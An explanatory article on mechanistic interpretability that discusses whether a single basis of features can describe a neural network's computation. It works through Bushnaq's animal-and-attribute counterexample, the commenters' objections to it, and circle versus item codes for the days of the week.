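# Whether one basis of features can describe a whole neural network

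## What a basis is and what it would mean for one to be enough

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which algorithms a trained neural network's weights carry out. A network's internal state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so researchers usually start by writing it as a sum of features drawn from one fixed list. A feature is a variable such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a day of the week". Researchers disagree about whether any single list of features can describe everything a network does.

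The word "Monday" in a language model illustrates the disagreement. One description gives each day of the week its own feature, so that the Monday feature is on only when the text concerns Monday. Another places the seven days on a circle, where Monday is a position and "three days later" is a turn through a fixed angle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models. But finding a circle does not settle the disagreement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses correlated one-dimensional features into few dimensions. Both descriptions can be accurate about the same activations. It is still unclear which one matches how the network uses those activations,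 and whether the answer must be the same throughout the network.

### Activation vectors and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running total, called the residual stream. The total starts as the token's initial vector. Each layer in turn takes a linear function of the total, computes something from it, and adds the result to the total. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

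A direction in this space is a vector used to measure activation vectors. The measurement is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation vector (3, 1) measures 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A neuron in the next layer computes the same kind of sum with its incoming weights, so those weights are the neuron's reading direction. A circuit is a part of the network that reads some variables in this way, computes with them and writes a result.

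### Bases, dictionaries and features

A basis is a set of directions that lets us write every activation vector as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. A basis for an *n*-dimensional space always has *n* directions. In the basis made of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 1) is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). In the basis made of (1, 0) and (1, 1), the same vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1).

The dot product of (3, 1) with (1, 0) is 3, but the sum contains only 2 of (1, 0) because the directions in that skewed basis overlap. To recover the 2, a neuron needs the weights (1, −1), which give zero on (1, 1). So a circuit can read a variable along a different direction from the one the variable contributes to the activation vector.

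A dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the space has dimensions, so a vector no longer has a unique description. For example, three vectors of length one in a plane, at 120° to each other, sum to zero. Adding the same amount to all three coefficients therefore changes nothing, and every vector in the plane has infinitely many descriptions. The usual rule is to choose the description with the fewest nonzero coefficients. Interpretability researchers often call dictionaries "bases" too.

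A feature is a single variable that has a direction and takes a value on each input. Finding a direction that tracks Monday is evidence for a feature, but not evidence that the whole activation vector is a sum of such features. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of short research notes, Bushnaq separates three assumptions: that a feature's value is a single number, that a dot product recovers it, and that all the features, each multiplied by its value, add up to the activation vector. He argues that people tend to treat the third as following from the first two, but that it doesn't.

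There is no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the working definition "properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to", and admit that this is slightly circular. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares activations to a program's memory and feature directions to its variables. Someone reverse-engineering a program has to work out where one variable stops and the next begins, and what a variable means depends on what the program's operations do with it. On this view, to tell whether Monday is a variable, one has to look at what reads the activations as well as the activations themselves.

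### Rotating the coordinates

The raw coordinates of the residual stream have no special claim to be the right basis, and a small calculation shows why. Let the activation vector be (3, 1) and let a neuron in the next layer have the weights (2, −1). Its input is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Now rotate the activation space by about 53°, with the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

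The activation vector becomes (1, 3). To undo the rotation, we turn the next weights by the same angle, which gives (2, 1). The neuron's input is still 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so its output is unchanged even though every coordinate is different. The same method works with any invertible linear map, provided that we build its inverse into the next weights.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a transformer with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from the stream and the reverse rotation into every matrix that writes to it. The loss barely changed from about 3.02. They then trained a model with a different random rotation at every read and every write, and it learned essentially as well as the ordinary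 one. This does not show that layers use different features, because each rotation sits next to a full matrix that can absorb it. The experiment tests the coordinates in which the network stores its variables, not which variables it stores.

In practice, however, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of the same model reached extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates were arbitrary. The tentative explanation is Adam, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights during training), which rescales the update for each weight separately. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, describes a thought experiment in which one rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and then reverses the rotation. Plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam does not.

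### Why neurons are different

The argument from rotation fails when a function acts on each coordinate separately. The most common such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we apply the rotation *R* first, the vector becomes (2.6, 1.8). Both entries are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The axes a ReLU acts on are therefore different from every other direction, and Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. A transformer's design gives one to its MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that process each position separately, but not to its residual stream.

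A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sometimes this happens only because the features are rotated relative to the neurons. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with its own neuron, and rotate the pair by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers the original alignment.

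### Superposition

The other explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. At most *n* directions can be at right angles to one another in *n* dimensions, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. If each feature is rarely active, this interference is also rare, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of it.

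Shi and colleagues work through an extreme case in which two features share a single number. Feature A pushes the number to +1 and feature B pushes it to −1. One ReLU reads the positive part as A and another reads the negative part as B. This fails only when both features are active at once and cancel. If each is active independently on 5 per cent of inputs, the two ReLUs recover about 95 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers 50 per cent, however rare the features are. So the number of features a layer can hold depends on how they are read, and a poor score from a linear readout does not show that a feature is absent.

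Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. They said it was unclear what carries over to real networks.

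### How researchers look for features

Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest of the usual tools, finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It cannot return more directions than there are dimensions, so it cannot give a complete account if superposition is real.

The standard answer is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary. Its encoder *E* turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of values, most of them zero, and its decoder *D* rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of dictionary directions. In the form that Engels and colleagues give, training looks for the *E* and *D* that minimise

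$$\sum_{x} \Big[\, \lVert x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex) \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex) \rVert_0 \,\Big]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds λ for each active dictionary feature. (A count has no useful gradient, so in practice training uses a smoother penalty.) Representing the days of the week as seven separate directions, with one active at a time, adds λ per input, while representing them with two coordinates on a circle usually adds 2λ because both are in use. Other things equal, the objective therefore favours a separate feature for each day.

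The formula does not take into account what later layers use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this as a limit of the method, which breaks up the activations that enter and leave a mechanism but does not describe the mechanism itself. The paper uses "latent" for an entry in a learned dictionary, to distinguish it from the features the network itself uses. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it takes the input of a network component and learns to predict the component's output. Its dictionary features therefore approximate the component's computation, while an SAE's features describe only activations.

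To build a probe, a researcher names a property in advance, labels a set of inputs, and fits a function, usually linear, that predicts the property from the activation vector. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that a wide range of properties can be read linearly even from networks with random weights. They also cite experiments in which switching off a neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

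Testing whether a model uses a feature requires an intervention. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the activation vector from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue. For example, a model asked which day comes four days after Thursday should answer Monday. If the experimenter copies in the part of the vector thought to represent the day from a run that starts on Tuesday, the answer should change to Saturday. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, swaps of this kind in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the answer as the geometry of the circle predicts. This is good evidence that the plane of the circle represents the day, but weaker evidence about how later layers read the plane, because the swap would change seven day directions lying in the plane just as it changes the plane's two coordinates.

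### What "enough" has to mean

Researchers assemble features into a computational graph, with a node for each feature at each layer and an edge wherever one feature's value affects another's. A circuit is a small piece of this graph. When the nodes come from a learned dictionary, the graph often needs "error nodes" for whatever the dictionary does not reconstruct.

The choice of basis determines how many edges a circuit has. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of directions $d_i$ with values $c_i$, and a circuit reads along the direction $r$. What the circuit receives is

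$$r \cdot a = \sum_i c_i \,(r \cdot d_i)$$

so each feature whose direction overlaps with $r$ contributes an edge. If $r$ coincides with one direction of a basis at right angles, there is one edge. If $r$ leans equally towards a thousand of them, there are a thousand edges, each with a weight of about 0.03, and one cannot drop them without losing the signal.

Any basis, including the raw coordinates, can express any activation vector, so graphs drawn in different bases can all compute the right answer. For a basis to be enough, its coefficients should also be the quantities the circuits take as input, which keeps the number of edges in the graph small. How well a basis meets this standard is a matter of degree and depends on which circuits one counts.

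### Whole network, layer or circuit

The claim that a network has a basis comes in three strengths, which people often confuse. The strongest is that one list of directions serves the whole network. This is conceivable because all layers write into the same residual stream, but the standard tools do not assume it. Researchers usually train each SAE at a single point in the stream, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) observes that nothing then ties the features of one layer to those of the next. It found three features in different layers with the identical description "references to coffee", which responded differently to the same text and had different effects when used to steer the model. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a more drastic result in networks trained on gene activity in single cells,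 where only 2 to 3 per cent of the dictionary features at any layer match one in the adjacent layer. Some of that turnover may come from the method, since separately trained SAEs can differ even on the same activations, but the result still gives little support to the idea of one list for the whole network.

A weaker claim is that each layer has its own list of features, and that everything reading from the layer uses the features on that list. Most work with SAEs relies on this assumption when it turns dictionary features into the nodes of a graph. Bushnaq rejects it. In his example, some circuits read individual animals and others read attributes such as size and furriness from the same activations. He sees no reason why circuits should share a basis just because they are in the same layer.

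If he is right, the remaining possibility is one basis per circuit. Each circuit that reads a layer would be simple in some set of directions, but another circuit may need a different set. Even this could fail for a circuit whose algorithm has several steps, if the steps need different directions.

The dispute is mainly over whether one basis can serve a whole layer or whether each circuit needs its own. Suppose two circuits read from the same activation vector. A circuit for recalling facts about Monday reads along a Monday direction, while a circuit for counting days forward reads the two coordinates of the circle. Each circuit then has a basis that suits it but doesn't suit the other circuit. Bushnaq's argument is largely about why the obvious fix of putting both sets of directions into one dictionary fails.

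## The argument that circuits in one layer can use different bases

Bushnaq opened his thread of research notes on 6 July 2024 but posted his argument against a shared basis later, probably in spring 2025. A reply to the post mentions attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that he and his colleagues announced on 25 January 2025. In *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, which runs from newest to oldest, his answers to the objections appear next to an exchange about OpenAI's $300 billion valuation, which was then in the news. The short post describes an imaginary language model that satisfies two common assumptions about features and breaks a third. It reports no experiment.

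### The three assumptions

In symbols, with $a(x)$ for the activation vector at some layer on the input $x$, the three assumptions are:

1. Features are scalar: feature *i* has a single number, $c_i(x)$, as its value.
2. Features are linearly readable: $c_i(x) \approx f_i \cdot a(x)$ for some direction $f_i$.
3. Features form a basis, or at least a dictionary, so that all the features the model represents at that layer add up to the activation vector:

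$$a(x) = \sum_i c_i(x)\, f_i$$

The first two assumptions apply to each feature separately, so if they hold for every feature on a list, they still hold when someone adds another variable that a dot product recovers. The third applies to the list as a whole. Adding a feature with a nonzero value changes the sum but not the activation vector that the sum must equal. A list can therefore satisfy the third assumption only if it contains the right features and no others, and the first two assumptions do not determine which features those are.

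Researchers usually call these assumptions the "linear representation hypothesis", but they differ on what it includes. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks keep or lose old skills as they learn new ones, treats it as a single working assumption that features are directions and a layer's activation is a linear combination of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits it into two claims. Linear representation, roughly Bushnaq's third assumption, means that the network embeds its features linearly in the activations. Linear accessibility, roughly Bushnaq's second, means that a linear function can decode them.

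There is also an unstated assumption that it makes sense to describe a model as having elementary features at all. Bushnaq numbers this assumption zero and accepts it for the sake of argument. Others doubt it. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out how hard it is to define what it would mean for each represented variable to have a single meaning.

### A version with two attributes

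The argument is easiest to check in two dimensions. Let "furry" be the direction (1, 0) and "large" the direction (0, 1). A bear is furry and large, so let "bear" be (0.71, 0.71). A mouse is furry and small, so let "mouse" be (0.71, −0.71). Here 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded, so all four directions have length one. Suppose four circuits in the next layer each read one of these directions.

When the text mentions a bear, the activation vector is (0.71, 0.71). The furry and large circuits each read 0.71, the bear circuit reads 1 and the mouse circuit reads 0. Each value is a single number that a dot product gives exactly, so the first two assumptions hold for all four features.

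The attributes alone rebuild the vector:

$$0.71 \times (1, 0) + 0.71 \times (0, 1) = (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

So do the animals alone:

$$1 \times (0.71,\ 0.71) + 0 \times (0.71,\ -0.71) = (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

The third assumption requires summing over all four features, which gives (1.42, 1.42), twice the activation vector. Every vector in the plane is doubled in the same way, because furry and large form one orthogonal basis, bear and mouse form another, and each basis gives the whole vector on its own. Superposition does not cause the doubling, since neither basis has more directions than the plane has dimensions.

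Dropping two of the features would save the third assumption, but two of the circuits would then each take an input that is no longer on the list. If the list has only animals, the furry circuit's input becomes 0.71 × bear + 0.71 × mouse. This description is still simple with two animals, but it gets complicated with more.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Bushnaq imagines a model that has a feature for each of 1,000 animals and stores these features in a 50-dimensional subspace. Fifty attributes, such as furriness, size and tail length, span the same subspace, so each animal is a particular combination of attribute values. The animal features are sparse, since most texts mention few animals or none, but almost every attribute has a nonzero value whenever a text mentions any animal.

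Circuits that recall facts read the animal directions. In one example, a circuit takes "cat" together with "space" and strengthens the association with rainbows. Other circuits read attribute directions. For instance, one might connect a furry animal in the room with trouble for people with allergies. Circuits unrelated to animals may also read the size direction, if the model uses the same direction for the size of houses and economies.

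Suppose the attribute directions are at right angles to each other and all directions have length one. The squares of an animal's fifty coordinates then add up to one, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√50, or 0.14. Two animals with unrelated attributes also have a dot product of about 0.14, positive or negative. On a text about an elephant, the elephant circuit's input is 1 and a parrot circuit's input is around 0.14, which a threshold can remove. The word "approximately" in the second assumption allows for these small nonzero values.

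The choice of basis now determines how complicated each circuit looks in a graph of the model's computation:

| Features used as nodes | Connections into a circuit that reads "elephant" | Connections into a circuit that reads "size" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 |

The single connection in the top row is a slight simplification. The elephant direction overlaps a little with every other animal's direction, so there are 999 more connections, each with a weight of about 0.14. The circuit's threshold discards their effect, so a researcher can leave them out of the graph without changing what the circuit does. The size circuit has connections of the same weight to all 1,000 animals, but these are its only input, so removing them would change what it does.

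On a single input, the animal graph is simpler than the table suggests. Only a few animals are active at once, as Bushnaq notes, so only a few of the thousand connections carry any signal. A graph drawn for one sentence about an elephant would show one connection from "elephant" to the size circuit. But a researcher who wants to know what the circuit does in general would see a thousand separate links from animals, with nothing to indicate that size is what they have in common.

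In the attribute graph, however, the attributes are rarely zero, so the elephant circuit has about fifty active connections every time an elephant appears.

### Why a larger dictionary does not fix it

The natural response is to put all 1,050 directions into one dictionary. That is possible, and Bushnaq gives a construction. Write $f_i$ and $c_i$ for the animal directions and their values, and $f'_j$ and $c'_j$ for the attributes. Since each set rebuilds the vector alone, half of one plus half of the other rebuilds it too:

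$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{c_i(x)}{2}\, f_i \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{50} \frac{c'_j(x)}{2}\, f'_j$$

In the plane, the bear vector becomes 0.5 × bear + 0.355 × furry + 0.355 × large, which correctly sums to (0.71, 0.71). But the dictionary's coefficients no longer match the circuits' inputs. The bear circuit reads 1 where the dictionary has 0.5, and the furry circuit reads 0.71 where the dictionary has 0.355.

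No way of splitting the vector between the animals and the attributes makes both sets of coefficients right. If the animals supply a share *t* of the vector, the attributes have to supply 1 − *t*. The animal coefficients are right only when *t* is 1, and the attribute coefficients only when *t* is 0. A better encoder can't help either, because requiring the right coefficients fixes all of them, and the features weighted by them add up to twice the vector.

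Part of the mismatch is only a matter of scale. A dictionary whose directions were half as long could keep the full coefficients, with 1 for bear and 0.71 for furry, and still add up correctly. What it could not repair is the connections. The bear circuit's input would still be

$$0.5 \;+\; 0.355 \times 0.71 \;+\; 0.355 \times 0.71 \;\approx\; 1$$

with half coming from "bear" and the other half from "furry" and "large". In the full example, the elephant circuit gets half its input from the elephant feature and half from fifty attributes, and the size circuit gets half from size and half from 1,000 animals. Both circuits now look messy, whereas each of the smaller dictionaries at least left one of them clean. Bushnaq calls this "the worst of both worlds".

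The extra connections also affect experiments. Suppose a researcher switches off the bear feature in the combined dictionary to find out whether the bear circuit depends on it. The remaining vector is (0.355, 0.355), and the circuit still reads 0.5. The researcher would conclude that the feature accounts for half of the circuit's input, although the circuit reads only the bear direction.

Sparsity does not justify the third assumption here, although one commenter thought it would, since methods from compressed sensing can often recover the true description from an overcomplete set of features if it has few nonzero coefficients. The description with the fewest nonzero coefficients is "elephant" alone, so these methods would find the animals and leave out the attributes. They could not find the values the circuits read, which are 1 for elephant and about 0.14 for each attribute, because the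 features multiplied by those values do not add up to the activation vector.

### Are the attributes the real units?

The most persistent objection is that the example has only fifty features. The commenter chanind argued that the attributes are the "base units", which can vary freely, while "elephant" is a name for attributes that commonly occur together. On this view, a good dictionary would learn the attributes, just as it should learn "red" and "triangle" separately and not "red triangle". Under this objection, the third assumption is still a separate one, but the model doesn't break it, because the fifty attributes add up to the activation vector exactly. The objection is to the claim that animals are among the model's elementary features, so it belongs with assumption zero.

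Bushnaq replies that the network's raw coordinates are base units in the same sense. Every feature is some combination of neurons, but nobody concludes from this that neurons are the right description, because a circuit written in terms of neurons is usually unreadable. A graph made only of attributes has the same problem on a smaller scale. Most directions in the fifty-dimensional space have no circuits attached to them, and the list of attributes does not show which ones do.

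Another exchange in the thread supports him. J Bostock asked what would distinguish a tiny elephant from a new animal that looks like one, and suggested that the difference lies in what the model does later. Suppose the new animal has a purple spleen and none of the fifty attributes concerns spleens. The model can still produce this fact if a later layer outputs "purple" whenever the direction for this animal and the word "spleen" occur together. The model then uses the animal's direction to retrieve information that its attributes don't contain, so describing the direction only as a sum of attributes leaves out this use.

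Whether the objection succeeds depends on the definition of a feature. If features are the smallest set of quantities from which one can work out everything else, chanind is right that the attributes are enough. If they are the quantities that circuits take as input, the animals are features too. The objection shows that the argument against a single basis depends on the second definition, which is the one that matters for reverse-engineering a network.

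### Tiny elephants and cute rabbits

The same commenter argued that the model could not represent a tiny elephant. In this scheme, an elephant is the collection of attributes that elephants usually have, including being large. The objection challenges the second assumption, since it implies that "elephant" and "size" cannot both be readable when they conflict.

Bushnaq answers that the model can add the two directions and accept some interference. This would work badly in the plane, where subtracting "large" from the bear vector gives (0.71, −0.29) and lowers the bear circuit's reading from 1 to about 0.3. In fifty dimensions, however, size makes up only a small part of the elephant vector. Subtracting the size direction lowers the elephant reading by about 0.14, to 0.86, and gives a size reading of −0.86, so both circuits get a clear signal. A model could also store facts about tiny elephants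 in a circuit that reads the sum of the two directions.

The model can attach only a limited number of attributes in this way. If each one disturbs the elephant reading by 0.14 and all the disturbances lower it, about seven of them cancel it completely. Seven is roughly √50, which Bushnaq gives as the order of magnitude for the number of attributes that can be on at once. He adds that the number is lower if the network also has to compute with them. He also points out that a model with random feature directions has the same limit, so the limit is not specific to his example.

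Theory supports him. According to Shi and colleagues, bounds proved by Garg and colleagues show that the number of dimensions needed for linear reading grows nearly as the square of the number of features active at once, so fifty dimensions allow on the order of seven active features. This guarantee covers every possible combination of active features, and average performance can be better, for instance when the disturbances have random signs and partly cancel.

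The objection does hold against a stronger claim, that a model of this kind could represent an elephant and also set all fifty attributes to arbitrary values. As chanind put it, if the elephant direction is (1, 0, −1), one cannot change all three numbers and still have the elephant direction. Bushnaq concedes this, but his model can represent a rabbit plus a few attributes that are either present or absent. The rabbit circuits still respond, and a circuit for an attribute that is present reads 1 plus the value rabbits normally have for it.

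As a result, a "cute rabbit" is slightly cuter than either "cute" or "rabbit" alone. Bushnaq does not find this strange, since his own associations seem to work the same way, and it is not obviously a defect in a network. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and can have similar directions. Each then strengthens the reading of the other and makes it easier to decode. Overlap can also do harm by suppressing an active feature.

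### Giving each animal a part of its own

An elephant and a rabbit with exactly the same attributes are a harder case for the original example, because they are the same vector in a space spanned by the attributes. Similar animals are also hard to distinguish. Most pairs of animals in the example are nearly at right angles, but the pairs a model is most likely to confuse are closer together. If a lion and a tiger agree on 45 of the fifty attributes and have opposite values on the other five, their dot product is (45 − 5)/50 = 0.8, so a circuit for facts about tigers has to distinguish a reading of 1 from a reading of 0.8.

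Bushnaq says the complete overlap between animals and attributes is not essential. His variant puts the 1,000 animals in 100 dimensions. Fifty correspond to attributes as before, and in the other fifty each animal has a random direction that works as a label. If the attribute and label parts are equally long, an elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes have a dot product of about 0.5, and circuits can tell them apart. The dot product of the lion and the tiger drops from 0.8 to about 0.4.

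He expected the same problem to arise for any dictionary in this variant, said he should check this when he was more awake, and later added that he still thought it was right. The variant addresses the complaint that the model doesn't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. But it also allows a new dictionary, with one direction for each of the 1,000 labels and one for each of the fifty attributes. These do add up to the activation vector without counting anything twice, because the label accounts for one half of the space and the attributes for the other.

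Whether this dictionary is good enough depends on what the fact circuits read. If the elephant circuit reads only the label, it and each attribute circuit have one connection, and the third assumption holds. If it reads the whole elephant direction, it has 51 connections, getting half of its input from the label and half from the fifty attributes. The graph is then messy again, and Bushnaq's argument holds.

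There is some reason to expect circuits to read the whole direction. A circuit that does so gets a signal of 1, while one that reads only the label gets 0.71 because it ignores half of the evidence. The disturbance from an unrelated animal is about 0.1 in both cases. But attributes that often vary are unreliable evidence, and a circuit that recognises elephants partly by their greyness will respond less to pink ones. The commenter chanind had already noted that if no pink elephant appears in training, nothing pushes the circuit to separate "elephant" from "elephant and grey". So whether a circuit reads the whole direction may depend on how much the concept's attributes vary in the training data.

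### What happens when the model learns something new

Adam Newgas raised a different problem. Suppose a model represents animals only by their attributes, and someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data) to learn which animal names score well in Scrabble. The model adds a Scrabble attribute. An old circuit that stores the fact that elephants are afraid of mice still reads the old combination of attributes, because the new data contained nothing about fear. New circuits read the old combination plus the Scrabble attribute. These combinations are two different directions, so a tool that labelled the old one "elephant" must now account for both. In a model with a separate label for elephants, both circuits would share that label.

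Like chanind's objection, this one is about whether "elephant" is a real feature of the model, not whether features add up to the activation vector. Bushnaq agrees that a tool should not treat the two inputs as the same feature, but he argues that ordinary dictionaries face the same problem. Fine-tuning can crowd new features near the elephant direction, and the model may shift that direction slightly to reduce interference. Circuits from before and after the shift then read different vectors. Bushnaq thinks Newgas might regard the change in the animal model as worse because it has a meaning, while the shift in an ordinary model is arbitrary. He does not see why that should matter, as long as the tool is precise enough to detect the difference.

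The new elephant direction would be close to the old one. If the Scrabble attribute is about as large as the others, the angle between the two directions is 8°, and their dot product is 0.99 when both have length one. The old circuits would therefore still work almost unchanged. A tool would need to be very precise to separate two directions this close, and few people would want it to list them as unrelated features. The objection doesn't refute the example, but it shows that counting one feature for each direction a circuit reads can produce a long list of near duplicates.

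### Mixing both kinds of feature

Logan Riggs, another commenter, suggested choosing features separately for each input. An ordinary rabbit would be "bunny". A particularly cute one would be "bunny" plus 0.2 of "cute", which is much shorter than a mixture of many animals or a list of fifty attributes. This follows the principle of minimum description length, under which the best description is the shortest. He concluded that features can form a basis but don't have to, and that requiring one may make the description longer than necessary.

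This argument comes closest to saving the third assumption, because on each input the chosen features add up to the activation vector. If we make the bear from the earlier example a bit furrier, its vector becomes (0.91, 0.71). The short description, bear + 0.2 × furry, adds up to this vector, but the furry circuit reads 0.91, not 0.2. For an ordinary bear, the description has no furry term, yet the furry circuit still reads 0.71. The mixed description summarises one activation vector well, but its coefficients are not the circuits' inputs, so it does not produce a simpler graph of the computation.

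Riggs also seems to have wanted a simple account of the computation, since he asked for the description that reflects the model's computation more simply. Finding it would require measuring the length of the whole explanation, including the connections, and not only the list of active features. As a step towards this, Bushnaq proposes first splitting the weights into simple circuits and then seeing which directions each one reads and writes, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) does for toy models.

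### From possible to common

One counterexample is enough to prove that the third assumption does not follow from the first two, and none of the objections undermines that proof. But the counterexample is not evidence of how often training produces such a model, as Bushnaq acknowledges. His "current dumb guess" is that features are mostly linearly readable, but are not all scalar and do not form a basis. He thinks cases like the animal example would be very common, given how many circuits a language model seems to contain.

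A somewhat better argument is that storing a bear as furry and large uses fewer of the layer's dimensions. The attribute circuits can use that representation directly, whereas if the model stored bears in a random direction, it would also have to write the attributes separately. But storing animals by their attributes makes similar animals harder to tell apart and an animal's attributes harder to change. How training balances these effects probably depends on how many facts the model has to keep about each animal and how often the text describes animals that aren't typical.

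Probes cannot show how common such cases are, because a dot product can read any direction in the plane of "bear" and "furry", whether or not a circuit uses that direction. The relevant evidence would come from intervening on two circuits that take their input from the same subspace, and showing that each responds to its own directions and that each circuit's directions look complicated in the other's basis.

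## Individual items and shared rotations

The days of the week are the most studied case in which two kinds of circuit, one that recalls facts about a day and one that counts forward, might use the same activations. Because there are only seven days, we can write out the representation that suits each circuit and compare the resources each requires.

### Two codes for seven days

Number the days from Monday = 1 to Saturday = 6, with Sunday as 0. In the individual-item representation, or item code for short, each day has its own axis in a seven-dimensional space. Monday is the vector with a 1 in Monday's place and zeros elsewhere, and any two days are at right angles. In the simplest shared-rotation representation, the circle code, day *k* is a point in a plane:

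$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

This puts Sunday at (1, 0), Monday at (0.62, 0.78) and Tuesday at (−0.22, 0.97), with 51.4° between neighbours.

Moving forward by a fixed number of days is a linear map in both codes. In the item code, the map moves the 1 to a different position. In the circle code, it rotates the plane by 51.4° for each day moved, whatever the starting day.

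The circle code also records which days are close together. The dot product of two neighbouring days is 0.62, and it falls to −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. In the item code, the dot product of any two different days is zero, so Tuesday is no closer to Monday than Friday is. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that a list of features leaves out this structure. Suppose someone took a perfect list of a layer's features and the inputs on which each is active, and built a substitute activation space by giving the features random, nearly perpendicular directions. Mendel expects the substitute to be less useful to a model. In the week example, a circuit that looks up facts about Monday would work once it had the new Monday direction, but no single rotation in a plane would carry each day to the next.

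### The circle is one plane out of three

The two codes are more closely related than they look. In the seven-dimensional space of the item code, take the constant direction $w = (1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt{7}$ and, for *m* = 1, 2 and 3, the pair of vectors $u_m$ and $v_m$ with entries

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{7}}\cos\frac{2\pi m j}{7} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{7}}\sin\frac{2\pi m j}{7}, \qquad j = 0, \dots, 6.$$

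These seven vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, so they form a basis, called the Fourier basis. In this basis, day *k* has the coordinate $1/\sqrt{7}$ along the constant direction, and its position in plane *m* is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{7}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m k}{7}\right).$$

Replacing *k* with *k* + *s* leaves the constant coordinate unchanged and rotates plane *m* by 2π*ms*/7. Moving one day later therefore reshuffles the axes of the item code or, equivalently, rotates the three planes by 51.4°, 102.9° and 154.3°. The circle code keeps the first plane, rescales it, and drops the other five dimensions.

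The missing planes are what keep the days separate in the item code. If θ is the angle between two days on the circle, their dot product in the full space is

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\,(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta + 2\cos 3\theta).$$

For neighbouring days, this is (1 + 1.25 − 0.45 − 1.80)/7 = 0. The first plane makes neighbours similar, and the other two cancel that similarity.

If a layer holds all three planes at equal strength, we cannot determine from its activations whether the network uses the item axes or the Fourier basis, because the two are rotated coordinates for the same space. The answer depends on which directions the circuits read. If the layer holds only the first plane, the seven day directions still exist but overlap, and every circuit that looks up a single day has to handle the overlap.

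### What each code costs

To recall a fact about Monday from the item code, a neuron needs one nonzero weight. Its input is 1 on Monday and 0 on every other day. On the circle, it needs the two weights (0.62, 0.78). Its input is 1 on Monday but still 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, so it also needs a threshold between those values. With *n* items on the circle, the gap that the threshold has to fit into is

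$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{20}{n^2}.$$

The gap is 0.38 for the seven days of the week, 0.13 for the twelve months, 0.034 for the 24 hours of a day and 0.002 for the 100 years of a century. For months, it is about as small as the interference between unrelated animals in Bushnaq's fifty-dimensional example. A network can widen the gap by making the circle larger, but keeping the same gap with ten times as many items would require a circle about a hundred times as large.

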